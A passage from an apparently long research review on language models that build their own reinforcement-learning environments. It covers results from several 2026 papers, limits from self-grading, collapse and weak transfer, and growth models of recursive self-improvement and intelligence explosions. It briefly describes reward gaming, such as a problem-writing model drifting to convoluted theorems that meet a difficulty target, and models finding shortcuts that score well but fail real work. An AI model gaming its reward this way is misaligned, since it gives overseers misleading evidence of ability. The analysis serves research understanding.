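Removing either the documents or the memory eliminated about 60% of the gain. Without documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The memory kept the designer working from environments that the solver had recently found hard, but it did not affect variety. The simpler reward, which measured how far the solver's success on an environment departed from its recent average on that skill, kept about 70% of the gain, so the hints helped but were not essential.

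The GPT-5.5 result is the most interesting for the loop. The small model learned less from a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, than from environments it wrote for itself during training. This could mean that fitting the environments to the learner matters more than the designer's general ability. However, GPT-5.5 had no memory of the solver's results to work from, and its environments were far less varied, scoring 0.12 for diversity compared with 0.68 for SPADE's. A fair comparison would let GPT-5.5 adapt its environments too.

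### Designing from a record of failures

SPADE's designer learns from scores what suits the solver, while other systems give the designer an account of what went wrong. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) takes the second approach with a much smaller design task. Its testbed is a grid puzzle in which several agents have to reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. Ordinary software generates the puzzles from 24 settings, three for each of eight grid sizes: that size's share of the training puzzles, the proportion of holes, and how often an agent has to wait for another to pass.

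After each stage of training, the current model receives a breakdown of its failures by type and grid size, and proposes settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of training with Qwen3-4B. All the training puzzles had two agents, while the test puzzles had three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
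|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| RL with one random configuration | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| RL, with the original model redesigning | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| RL, with the current model redesigning | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

Ordinary RL on randomly configured puzzles produced most of the improvement. Having the current model redesign the environment added another 11.3, 6.5 and 3.6 points. However, random configuration is a weak baseline, and a schedule designed by an expert would have been a stronger one. The trained model also beat GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and Kimi K2.5. Chen and colleagues present this partly as evidence that it designs environments better than those models do, but the scores appear to come from the models' own attempts at the puzzles, which don't measure design ability.

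The result also depended on the wording of the designer's instructions. Chen and colleagues tried six versions and kept the one that did best on the test puzzles, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Telling the designer which round it was in helped, but adding details of the RL algorithm and its parameters cut the three-agent score to 38.8%, below the random configuration's score.

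In *TRACE* (April 2026), Kang, Suresh and colleagues diagnose an agent's weaknesses on more realistic tasks. A language model compares the agent's successful and failed attempts and lists the skills that were missing. The system keeps a skill if it is missing in at least 10% of failures and is missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. On a customer-service benchmark, one missing skill was giving tools the right details. In one failure, the agent looked up an order paid for by credit card, then sent the refund to a gift card.

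A second model then writes an environment for each missing skill. For each environment, RL trains a separate adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model. Finally, the system learns which adapter to switch on for each token.

With a 30B Qwen3 model, TRACE raised the pass rate from 32.9% to 48.2% on customer service, and from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B gained less, 9.1 and 5.2 points respectively, partly because it had fewer failures left to fix. TRACE removed 20–23% of the weaker model's failures and 16–18% of the stronger model's.

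Nearly half of the 15-point gain depended on how Kang and colleagues combined the adapters, not just on the environments. When they trained one adapter on all four customer-service environments together, the pass rate reached only 40.9%. With a single adapter, targeting also helped only modestly. One targeted environment gave 40.3%, against 38.4% for Agent World Model's general-purpose environments, a difference of three tasks out of 164.

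The customer-service diagnosis also drew on failures on the benchmark itself, so some of the improvement came from training aimed at that benchmark. Without further training, the agent's average score on a different tool-use benchmark rose about half as much as it did with training for that second benchmark.

### Whether a better model became a better designer

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues changed only the designer, using either the current model, which had practised the puzzles, or the original Qwen3-4B, which had not. The current model's designs led to scores that were 6.5 points higher with three agents, 5.5 with four and 2.7 with five. Neither model had been trained in design, so practice at solving the puzzles had carried over to choosing what to practise next, which is the third step of the environment loop on a small scale.

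The difference arose in the first round, when the original model put the entire budget into grids of 6×6 or smaller. The current model kept all eight sizes and gave only 5% of the budget to the hardest, where there was little to learn yet. A person could have prevented the original model's mistake with a single rule, which makes the difference less impressive. The five-agent difference is 24 puzzles out of 900, which could easily be noise. Choosing 24 numbers is also far easier than writing an environment, because the software already ensures that the puzzles work and grades them correctly.

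SPADE tests the harder skill, and its designer improved in some ways. The share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% at the start of the 30B run to 31% near the end. The share of physics environments that printed the governing formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%. The designer also learned to give more partial credit. But the programs did not become longer, contain more hidden state or cover more subjects, so in the terms of Li and colleagues' survey, the environments evolved in difficulty but not in scale.

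Liu and colleagues trained the model directly for this improvement, so it does not show that skill at solving carries over to design. The run without designer training or memory is relevant to that question but hard to interpret. The model kept writing new environments while being trained only to solve them, and its score fell 9.7 points to 40.5. With designer training added, still without memory, the score was 53.2, which looks like a very large benefit from training the designer.

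But a fixed set that the same model wrote before any training gave 51.4. An untrained designer can evidently write environments that help a little, so something else must have gone wrong in the 40.5 run. Training the shared weights only on solving may have damaged the model's ability to design, which would be the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. A run with memory but without designer training would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues have none.

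Evidence from question-writing systems also suggests that skill at solving problems does not easily carry over to designing them. Liu and colleagues report that both R-Zero and Tool-R0, a later system for tool use, worked better with separate models for designing and solving than with one shared model. If learning to solve made a model better at designing, sharing the weights should have helped. It may have helped a little, but training one model for two purposes is often unstable, which could have outweighed the benefit.

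TRACE offers no evidence either way. It does not train the model that designs the environments, which Kang and colleagues describe only as "an LLM-based generation agent", so the designer may have been much stronger than the model it designed them for.

### Whether the gains grew

To accelerate progress, a loop has to produce growing gains. SPADE's best average score came at step 303 of 400, so the last quarter of the run added nothing on that measure, although the model kept most of its gains. The cut-down versions peaked earlier, at step 111 for both the run without memory and the run without documents, and at step 175 for the run with GPT-5.5's fixed set. Adaptation prolonged the improvement considerably, but there is no sign that it made improvement speed up over time.

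The timing does not fit well with a strong loop. The share of suitably difficult environments was still 16% in the middle of the run and reached 31% only after step 340. By this measure, the designer was at its best when the average benchmark score had stopped rising. The solver may have been close to what a model of its size can learn from such games, in which case better environments would no longer have helped much. Benchmark percentages are also a poor way to detect acceleration, because the last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

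According to Liu and colleagues, R-Zero levelled off after a few rounds, while PasoDoble, a similar system that drew on an outside body of knowledge, kept improving for longer. Chen and colleagues report final scores, not scores for each round, so readers cannot tell whether the third round helped more than the second. TRACE diagnoses the original model and trains the adapters only once. Its customer-service score rose steadily as the number of rollouts grew to 5,120, but that shows the effect of more practice in the same environments, not of an improving model repeatedly redesigning them.

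### What people supplied, and what carries over to the frontier

People made many of the important design decisions in all three projects. For SPADE, they chose the six skills, the documents, the difficulty target and the learning algorithm. They also wrote long instructions on avoiding mistakes that designers tend to make, such as writing a success check that is already satisfied when the task begins, or requiring a date or identification number that the solver cannot find out.

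The instructions for TRACE's designer contain similar expertise. They tell it to aim for a success rate of roughly 30–60%, give partial credit, and run at least 100 attempts before finishing. Chen and colleagues built the whole puzzle generator and left the model to adjust it. So researchers supplied much of the judgement about what makes a good environment. A more capable model might need less of this guidance, but none of the experiments measured how performance changes without it.

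Small open models are useful because researchers can afford to train them repeatedly, removing one component of the method at a time. Experiments on them can show that a method works, and that it works on more than one model. Liu and colleagues also tried SPADE on a 30B model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, and the model improved on all four puzzle categories, by 2.6 to 9.6 points.

These experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect at a leading developer. Small models often have a lot of room for easy improvement, and TRACE gained less with the stronger of its two models. Liu and colleagues report that EvoEnv, another 2026 system in which one model writes and solves single-answer environments, raised a 4B model's score on eight tests from 72.4 to only 74.8. The scale of training is also very different. A SPADE run at its stated settings involves roughly 200,000 rollouts, while Reflection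 AI's Beam run had more than 500 times as many.

The comparison with fixed environments probably exaggerates the benefit as well, because leading developers keep replacing tasks that have become too easy for their models. To speed up progress at these developers, a model that designs its own environments would have to do better than the people who already adapt them, or do the same work at a much lower cost.

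The experiments could also understate what a frontier model could do. Liu and colleagues note that a designer cannot write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. A frontier model could write much richer environments than the text games a 30B model writes, and could probably test them more thoroughly. The GPT-5.5 comparison did not explore this, because the stronger model had no chance to respond to the learner.

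A better test of the loop would compare designers from the beginning and end of a run like SPADE's. Each would write environments for identical fresh copies of a third model, and researchers would measure how much those copies learn. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the improvement from one designer to the next grows or shrinks. Chen and colleagues' comparison of two designers comes closest to this test, but it covers one model, one kind of puzzle and 24 settings.

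## What limits learning from self-made environments

SPADE's average score stopped rising about three-quarters of the way through its 30B run. A loop at a leading developer could also stall if the model grades work badly, knows too little about a field to design useful practice in it, keeps producing similar tasks, or gains skills that don't extend beyond its environments. Each problem has a partial remedy, and most remedies bring in something from outside the model.

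### Grading work that the model cannot do

A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution. If it grades its own attempts, training can strengthen its mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can learn from its own grades. Each model answered a question many times, graded its answers and discarded those it graded poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 50% of all answers are correct and 60% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points, which is roughly what the model can gain by training on the kept answers.

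The result depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the skill of the grader. Suppose a fraction *a* of attempts are correct, and the grader approves a fraction *t* of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones. The share of approved attempts that are correct is

*at* ÷ (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose a grader approves 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 80% of the approved ones are correct. That share falls to 50% if 20% of attempts are correct, and to under 8% if 2% are. So even if the grader is no worse on hard tasks, most of the attempts it approves will be wrong when correct ones are rare.

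Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models. On school maths problems, the smallest models had no gap. With the more reliable grading methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing used to pre-train the model. On trivia, even a model with 72 billion parameters had a gap of less than one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

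The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but keeping just the answers it approved added 17 points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, although a computer program can easily check a four-by-four grid. A task that is easy for a program to check can therefore still be too hard for some models to check.

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on the maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models could learn more from their own grades, but they did not keep learning for more rounds.

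*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own grading with the true answers on logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The models trained on puzzles with a few people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
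|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own grades, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own grades, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own grades, easier puzzles first | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, easier puzzles first | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Three rounds of self-grading improved the smaller model less than one round of training on the true answers. The 12-billion-parameter version came much closer. When it also revised its answers in response to its own criticism, it rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round on the true answers. A second round on the true answers, which that comparison leaves out, added nearly seven points for the smaller model. Self-grading made the models more likely to be right on a single attempt but hardly changed how often they found at least one correct answer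 in 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that self-grading mostly makes models more consistent at what they can already do.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not make them better at checking their own solutions, even on the same task, though training them to check also improved their problem-solving. Developers who want models to build their own environments may therefore have to train them specifically to grade. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to favour their own answers and correct them poorly without outside feedback.

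### What execution and hidden answers change

Using code tasks removes much of the grading problem, because running a program gives the correct answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a 4B model wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. In some runs, a filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from 14% to around 70% in all of those runs, even when the model was rewarded simply for giving the same answer on repeated attempts. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in every run, even when the model was rewarded for matching the program's real output.

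The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to repeat the same wrong answer for full reward. A model rewarded for matching a program's real output trained on more and more programs whose output changed from run to run, so its score became mostly noise. In a simpler language whose programs always give one answer, the second failure disappeared, but the model still didn't improve. Checking that a task had a definite answer therefore mattered more than the choice of reward.

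A designer can also start from the answer and build a problem from it. For example, it could multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Grading is then easy, even if the designer could never have found the factors itself. SWE-smith uses the same method when it plants bugs in working software.

These methods work for a lot of coding and mathematics, but they need an answer that a program can compute or a designer can hide. They can also produce bad environments that run without errors, such as the many Agent World Model environments in which reviewers found bugs. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own grades for more open-ended material, including proofs and science questions, it gained only 1.6 points on a maths test and 2.9 on problems involving tables. They suspect that the model could not tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though the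 change in training material may also have contributed.

### Designing practice in an unfamiliar field

An environment designer also has to know what good work looks like. Participants in forum debates about self-improving AI disagree about whether building environments is one general skill or requires expertise in each field. On the optimistic view, a model could learn the routine parts of the job, such as turning its own difficulties into practice tasks and fixing training runs that go wrong. It could then learn new fields by creating its own practice tasks, which would make up for its inability to learn on the job as people do.

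Sceptics reply that this work is routine only for someone who already understands the field. A model can learn to spot an unstable training run without knowing the field. But to notice that another model has found a shortcut that scores well and would fail in real work, it has to understand that work. The sceptics make an exception for the few fields where a simple measure of success captures everything important.

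The best answer to the sceptics is that a model can understand a problem well enough to pose it before it can solve it. A student reading a textbook, for example, can notice that a passage is confusing before being able to resolve the confusion, and the confusion can become a practice task. Solving one problem then prepares the model to pose the next. The sceptics found this plausible but expected the process to be expensive. It might also produce many specialists instead of one model that is good at everything, because a developer can afford to train for any particular skill but not for every skill.

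*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides some evidence for the textbook argument. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer, so for a time they could check some facts that they could not yet produce.

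This stage requires some exposure to the subject. Davidson and colleagues asked leading models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which get progressively less coverage. Where coverage was thin, the models could neither recall the facts nor recognise them. This may help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. The tests also differed. Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own, and a model may be more likely to accept its own errors.

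After a fact changed, models trained on the new version gave the new answer but, when checking answers, still accepted the old one as well. A model that grades work on tax rules or drug guidelines could therefore pass outdated answers.

Recognising facts still falls far short of judging a legal brief or an engineering design. The more practical reply to the sceptics is that the designer can draw on outside information. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer with the same knowledge as the solver cannot set challenges beyond that knowledge, and SPADE learned much less without documents. Documents describe how people do a job, while records from users can show whether a client accepted the result or sent it back. Access to such information makes a general environment builder more plausible, but the sceptics are still partly right, because the model has to get the expertise for each field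 from somewhere.

### Running out of variety

When models train on text generated by earlier models, rarer information can gradually disappear from what they learn. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse. Sampling alone can cause it. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample can't learn about the disease or include it in text for later models, and it also trains on any errors in the sample.

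Collapse is much less of a threat if developers keep the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse occurred when they replaced the earlier data with each generation's synthetic text, but not when they added that text to a growing collection that still contained the real text.

Only part of the collapse problem carries over from imitating text to reinforcement learning (RL). A model that imitates text copies the errors in it. In RL, a working grader gives errors a low score, so they need not build up from one generation to the next. Song and colleagues describe a reliable checker as one of the most effective defences against collapse. But RL strengthens whatever already succeeds, and a rare correct approach can disappear before the model has used it often enough to learn it.

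Song and colleagues found that models' outputs became less varied over repeated rounds of self-improvement. The models became more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's outputs also became less varied when it wrote its own tasks, though more slowly if the task writer did not learn.

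*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem over a much longer run. A 7B model, the solver, tried to prove about 3,300 theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. For each unproved theorem, a second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related theorem for practice. The Conjecturer earned a higher reward when the practice theorem was difficult but not impossible. Over time it drifted towards long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them offered several alternative conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. These statements met the difficulty target, so the solver had more to train on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems than it did with cleaner practice.

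Bailey and colleagues corrected the drift with a third copy, the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They estimated that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about a percentage point depending on the data used. Showing the Conjecturer the unproved theorems made a larger difference. When it had neither those theorems nor the Guide, adding its practice theorems gave no improvement over ordinary RL on the original set. A Conjecturer that did not learn helped at first but soon ran out of useful problems.

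With all of these parts working, the 7B model proved more theorems than a 671B model that had four attempts at each. But the 7B model made over six million attempts in total, and it practised on the same theorems used to score it. The result is the best evidence that self-made practice can remain useful over a long run. However, people supplied the target theorems, and Bailey and colleagues refined the Guide's instructions by reading generated problems and looking for flaws.

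A solver that becomes too predictable can also stop its problem designer from learning. When Bailey and colleagues used a different learning method, the solver came to either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on any given problem. The Conjecturer, which designs the problems, earned no reward in either case, so it stopped improving.

The supply of new tasks can run short even when every task is sound. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the programs the model proposed were suitable for training. In another filtered run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while it contributed new problems, then more slowly as it replayed old ones, and stagnated after about 440. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside, which would serve much the same purpose in graded practice as keeping real text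 does in imitation.

### Skills that do not transfer

A model could overcome all of these problems and still be poor at work that nobody has built an environment for. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) considers this a major reason to doubt that automated AI research would quickly produce systems that excel at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that people can ruin a useful measure by optimising for it.

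Reed argues that most skills require practice and that AI companies lack the material for it. Programmers leave behind their code, but negotiators and fundraisers mostly leave descriptions of what they did. His example is the card game Dominion, which Claude writes persuasive advice about but does not play especially well. Learning more efficiently from each example would not help where there are no examples. He thinks simulation would not help either, because a simulator would have to know in advance how customers, voters or rivals will respond. He concludes that models will have to acquire most skills through slow and expensive deployment in the economy.

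Reed also points to how companies build environments now. Mechanize, which sells them, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if RL produced broad ability, this piecemeal work would be unnecessary and AI companies would have done more to demonstrate the broad gains. He notes that even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

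In experiments on self-made environments, models also improve on tasks they didn't practise, but they improve less when those tasks are less like the practice. SPADE's 30B model gained far more on puzzles similar to its games than on science questions or competition maths. Pu and colleagues' model practised predicting what programs would print, and it also became better at working out a program's input and at writing code. These results count against the strongest version of Reed's argument, in which practice improves only the task practised. But all these tests have answers that software can check, so the results provide no evidence about negotiation or running a company.

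Reed's argument works best against a loop that runs entirely inside a data centre. But developers already have many users, and a company could turn some of those users' work into environments if customers agreed to share it. Reed accepts this, and disagrees with faster forecasts largely about how long it would take. Many real outcomes, such as whether a new drug works or a business survives, take years to observe however good the environment builder is.

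He is less convincing when he doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop a system that learns any new job quickly. He says they would lack varied real problems to test it on. But they could leave several fields for which they already had environments out of training, then measure how fast the system learned each one. This test would not prove that the system could learn every job, but it would let them compare learning methods.

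The environment loop also needs less transfer than Reed's target does, because many of the skills for building environments are coding skills. The loop could therefore speed up AI research while leaving models weak at fundraising or diplomacy.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert makes the general case for scepticism in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He says runaway self-improvement requires three conditions: models improve their successors in a closed loop, the gains grow with each generation, and no efficiency is lost. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, so that progress looks "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Linear progress can still be rapid, and he expected a huge step forward in 2026.

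One of his reasons is that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The evidence on grading and transfer supports him here. Self-made practice works best when software can check the result, and it helps less as the test becomes less like the practice.

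The evidence on diversity fits Lambert's claim that adding more agents brings diminishing returns because similar models produce similar ideas. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the unguided Conjecturer supplied more practice, but the solver proved fewer theorems. The Guide and the unproved theorems reduced that loss, so the model alone doesn't determine the amount of repetition. Lambert adds two limits outside the training process. Few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day, and company leaders will still decide which projects get expensive computing time.

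The knowledge problem supports Lambert's argument least. A model that depends on documents and users is not in a closed loop, so it fails the first of his three conditions. But its progress could still accelerate if each generation learned more from the same outside material.

His forecast of roughly linear progress depends on whether the losses grow as models improve. A constant loss would weaken the loop but might not stop it from accelerating. The evidence is mixed. In Song and colleagues' tests, larger models learned more from their own grades, and in Qi and colleagues' tests, the larger model came closer to the results obtained with true answers. But Song and colleagues also found that a stronger model's mistakes are harder for a given checker to detect.

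Lambert argues more broadly that each advance makes the next one harder, and he quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This finding is weak evidence about AI research, where a company can add workers by running more copies of a model, and it doesn't show how quickly the losses would grow.

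## When the loop would make progress superexponential

Losses of this kind weaken the loop, but it can still accelerate progress if the gains are large enough. Economists who study innovation use a simple growth model to compare the two, and several groups have applied it to AI research. With a few more assumptions, the model also covers training environments. On most plausible numbers, a loop confined to building environments would make progress faster but leave it exponential. Progress would become superexponential only if returns to research were unusually high or the loop also helped automate the rest of AI research.

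### A growth model for research

The model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let *A* be the level of software, measured for example by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and let *R* be the research input, meaning all the effort that goes into improving the software. Leaving out a constant,

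growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Their ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

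Suppose people do all the research and their total effort grows at a steady rate *n*. Software then settles into exponential growth at the rate *r* × *n*, at which the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If effort stops growing, progress slows.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1.

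Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (*r* is about 0.6), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 1.5 times as many (*r* is about 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months however many doublings follow.

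### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Nobody has measured *r* for AI research done by AI. Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software that people improved, and Forethought bases much of its argument on those estimates.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

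Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, estimate how much each improvement adds to its playing strength and count the tests they run. The chess estimate is, more precisely, 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. Each of the other four estimates rests on a single average rate of improvement, which Epoch AI compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning also measure how much compute or data a system needs for training, whereas the threshold of 1 strictly applies to how efficiently a trained system runs.

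Forethought starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it by judgement. It allows up to a doubling for improvements that multiply together, such as better training combined with faster running, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers had more and more hardware for experiments while software improved, so some of the gains may be due to the hardware. For fixed hardware, Forethought cuts the range to about 0.5 to 2, which leaves it uncertain whether progress would be superexponential.

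A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. The objection applies to much of this literature. The equations are useful for identifying which quantities matter, but they can't make guesses at those quantities more reliable.

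*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is how quickly the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the one for capability also extends below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

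Automation would still matter if *r* fell short of the threshold. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI takes over all AI research when software is doubling every month, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows throughout, software improves roughly 30-fold in less than a year. Most of that speed comes from the sudden increase in the number of researchers, which Forethought guesses would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

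### Adding the environment loop

Building environments is only one part of AI research, so it gets a weight *s* in research input, meaning that 1% more environment-building counts as *s*% more research. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that the productivity of environment-building rises in proportion to *A*, because better models build environments faster, and that all outside inputs, including staff and chips, together grow at the rate *n*.

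Research input then grows at *n* plus *s* times the growth rate of software. In steady growth, software grows *r* times as fast as research input. If *g* is the growth rate of software,

*g* = *r* × (*n* + *s* × *g*), which gives *g* = *r* × *n* ÷ (1 − *s* × *r*)

Without the loop, the growth rate would be *r* × *n*. The loop therefore multiplies it by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), where *k* = *s* × *r* is the loop gain, because each improvement leads to further ones. If software gets 1% better, research input rises by *s*%, which eventually makes software another *k*% better, then another *k*²%, and so on. When *k* is below 1, these gains shrink and add up to a finite total.

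An *r* of 1.2 is a little above the threshold for runaway progress under full automation. At that value, if environment-building has a weight of one third, *k* is 0.4 and progress is 1.67 times as fast. If the weight is 0.1, *k* is 0.12 and progress is 1.14 times as fast. The table gives the multiplier for other values.

| Returns to research | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
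| *r* = 0.7 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| *r* = 1.2 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| *r* = 2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| *r* = 4 | 1.25 | 1.67 | Runaway |

If *k* is below 1, progress is still exponential but faster. The loop multiplies the growth that outside inputs provide but can't replace it, so if companies stopped adding staff and chips, progress would slow even with the loop working well. If *k* is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs stay fixed. At exactly 1, it accelerates as long as outside inputs keep growing. With *r* at 1.2, environment-building would need a weight of at least 0.83 for *k* to reach 1, which would make it nearly all of AI research. Full automation means *s* equals 1, so the loop gain equals *r*.

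The runaway entry in the table deserves some caution because it uses an *r* of 4, the top of Forethought's range before its correction for hardware. The illustration already counts growing hardware among the outside inputs, so using the uncorrected figure attributes to research effort some progress that came from chips.

Progress can also be superexponential for a time even if *k* stays below 1. Suppose software would double every six months without the loop, and *r* is 1.2. As models take over more of the building and *s* rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and one third, the steady doubling time falls from 6 months to 5.3, 4.6 and 3.6. Once *s* stops rising, the doubling time settles at 3.6 months and the acceleration ends. An observer who saw only the early acceleration could easily mistake it for a runaway loop.

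Even if *s* jumped to one third overnight, growth would take time to reach its new rate, because software improvements have to accumulate before they can contribute much to research. If λ is 0.6 and outside inputs triple every year, growth gets only halfway to the new rate in the first 18 months.

### Runaway growth and the time for one cycle

In the standard equations, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this results from the modellers' choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, growth outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date. The environment model behaves similarly when *k* is exactly 1 and outside inputs keep growing.

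Ord's more practical point is about generation time, his term for how long it takes to go around the loop once. Suppose a generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, capability is 1,024 times as high. But it can't reach infinity at any date unless the generations keep getting shorter, however large the later jumps are. Ord expects a superexponential period to end when developers can't shorten generations any further.

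In the environment loop, each generation includes building and checking the environments, training on them and testing the new model. The RL run alone took four weeks for Reflection AI's Beam. Forethought replies that better algorithms can also shorten training. A 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. The two positions are compatible, since Ord does not deny that very large gains could come before the limit.

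### How much of AI research is environment-building

The value of *s* matters as much as *r*, but there is less evidence about it. One way to estimate it is from spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company divides its budget as effectively as it can, the share it spends on an input equals that input's weight in research. Public figures suggest that environments have a small share. The $1 billion that Anthropic has discussed spending on them is about a twentieth of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute. An *s* of 0.05 would make progress only 6% faster when *r* is 1.2. However, the two spending figures come from different companies, and they leave out the employees and compute that developers use to build their own environments.

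A much higher value comes from the forum commenter's guess that environments and other data work might be a third of AI research. Beren Millidge went further in a 2025 essay, arguing that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If *s* were 0.6 and *r* were 1.2, the loop would make progress 3.6 times as fast, but still not superexponential.

Millidge's claim covers much more than environments. Cunningham and colleagues note that it includes filtering pre-training text, which they think gives a one-time boost. They think data for later stages of training is easier to expand and automate, and they add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments. They also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data might never become a serious limit. Millidge's claim is also hard to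 turn into a value of *s*, because the share of past gains that came from data may differ from the share of today's research that better models could speed up.

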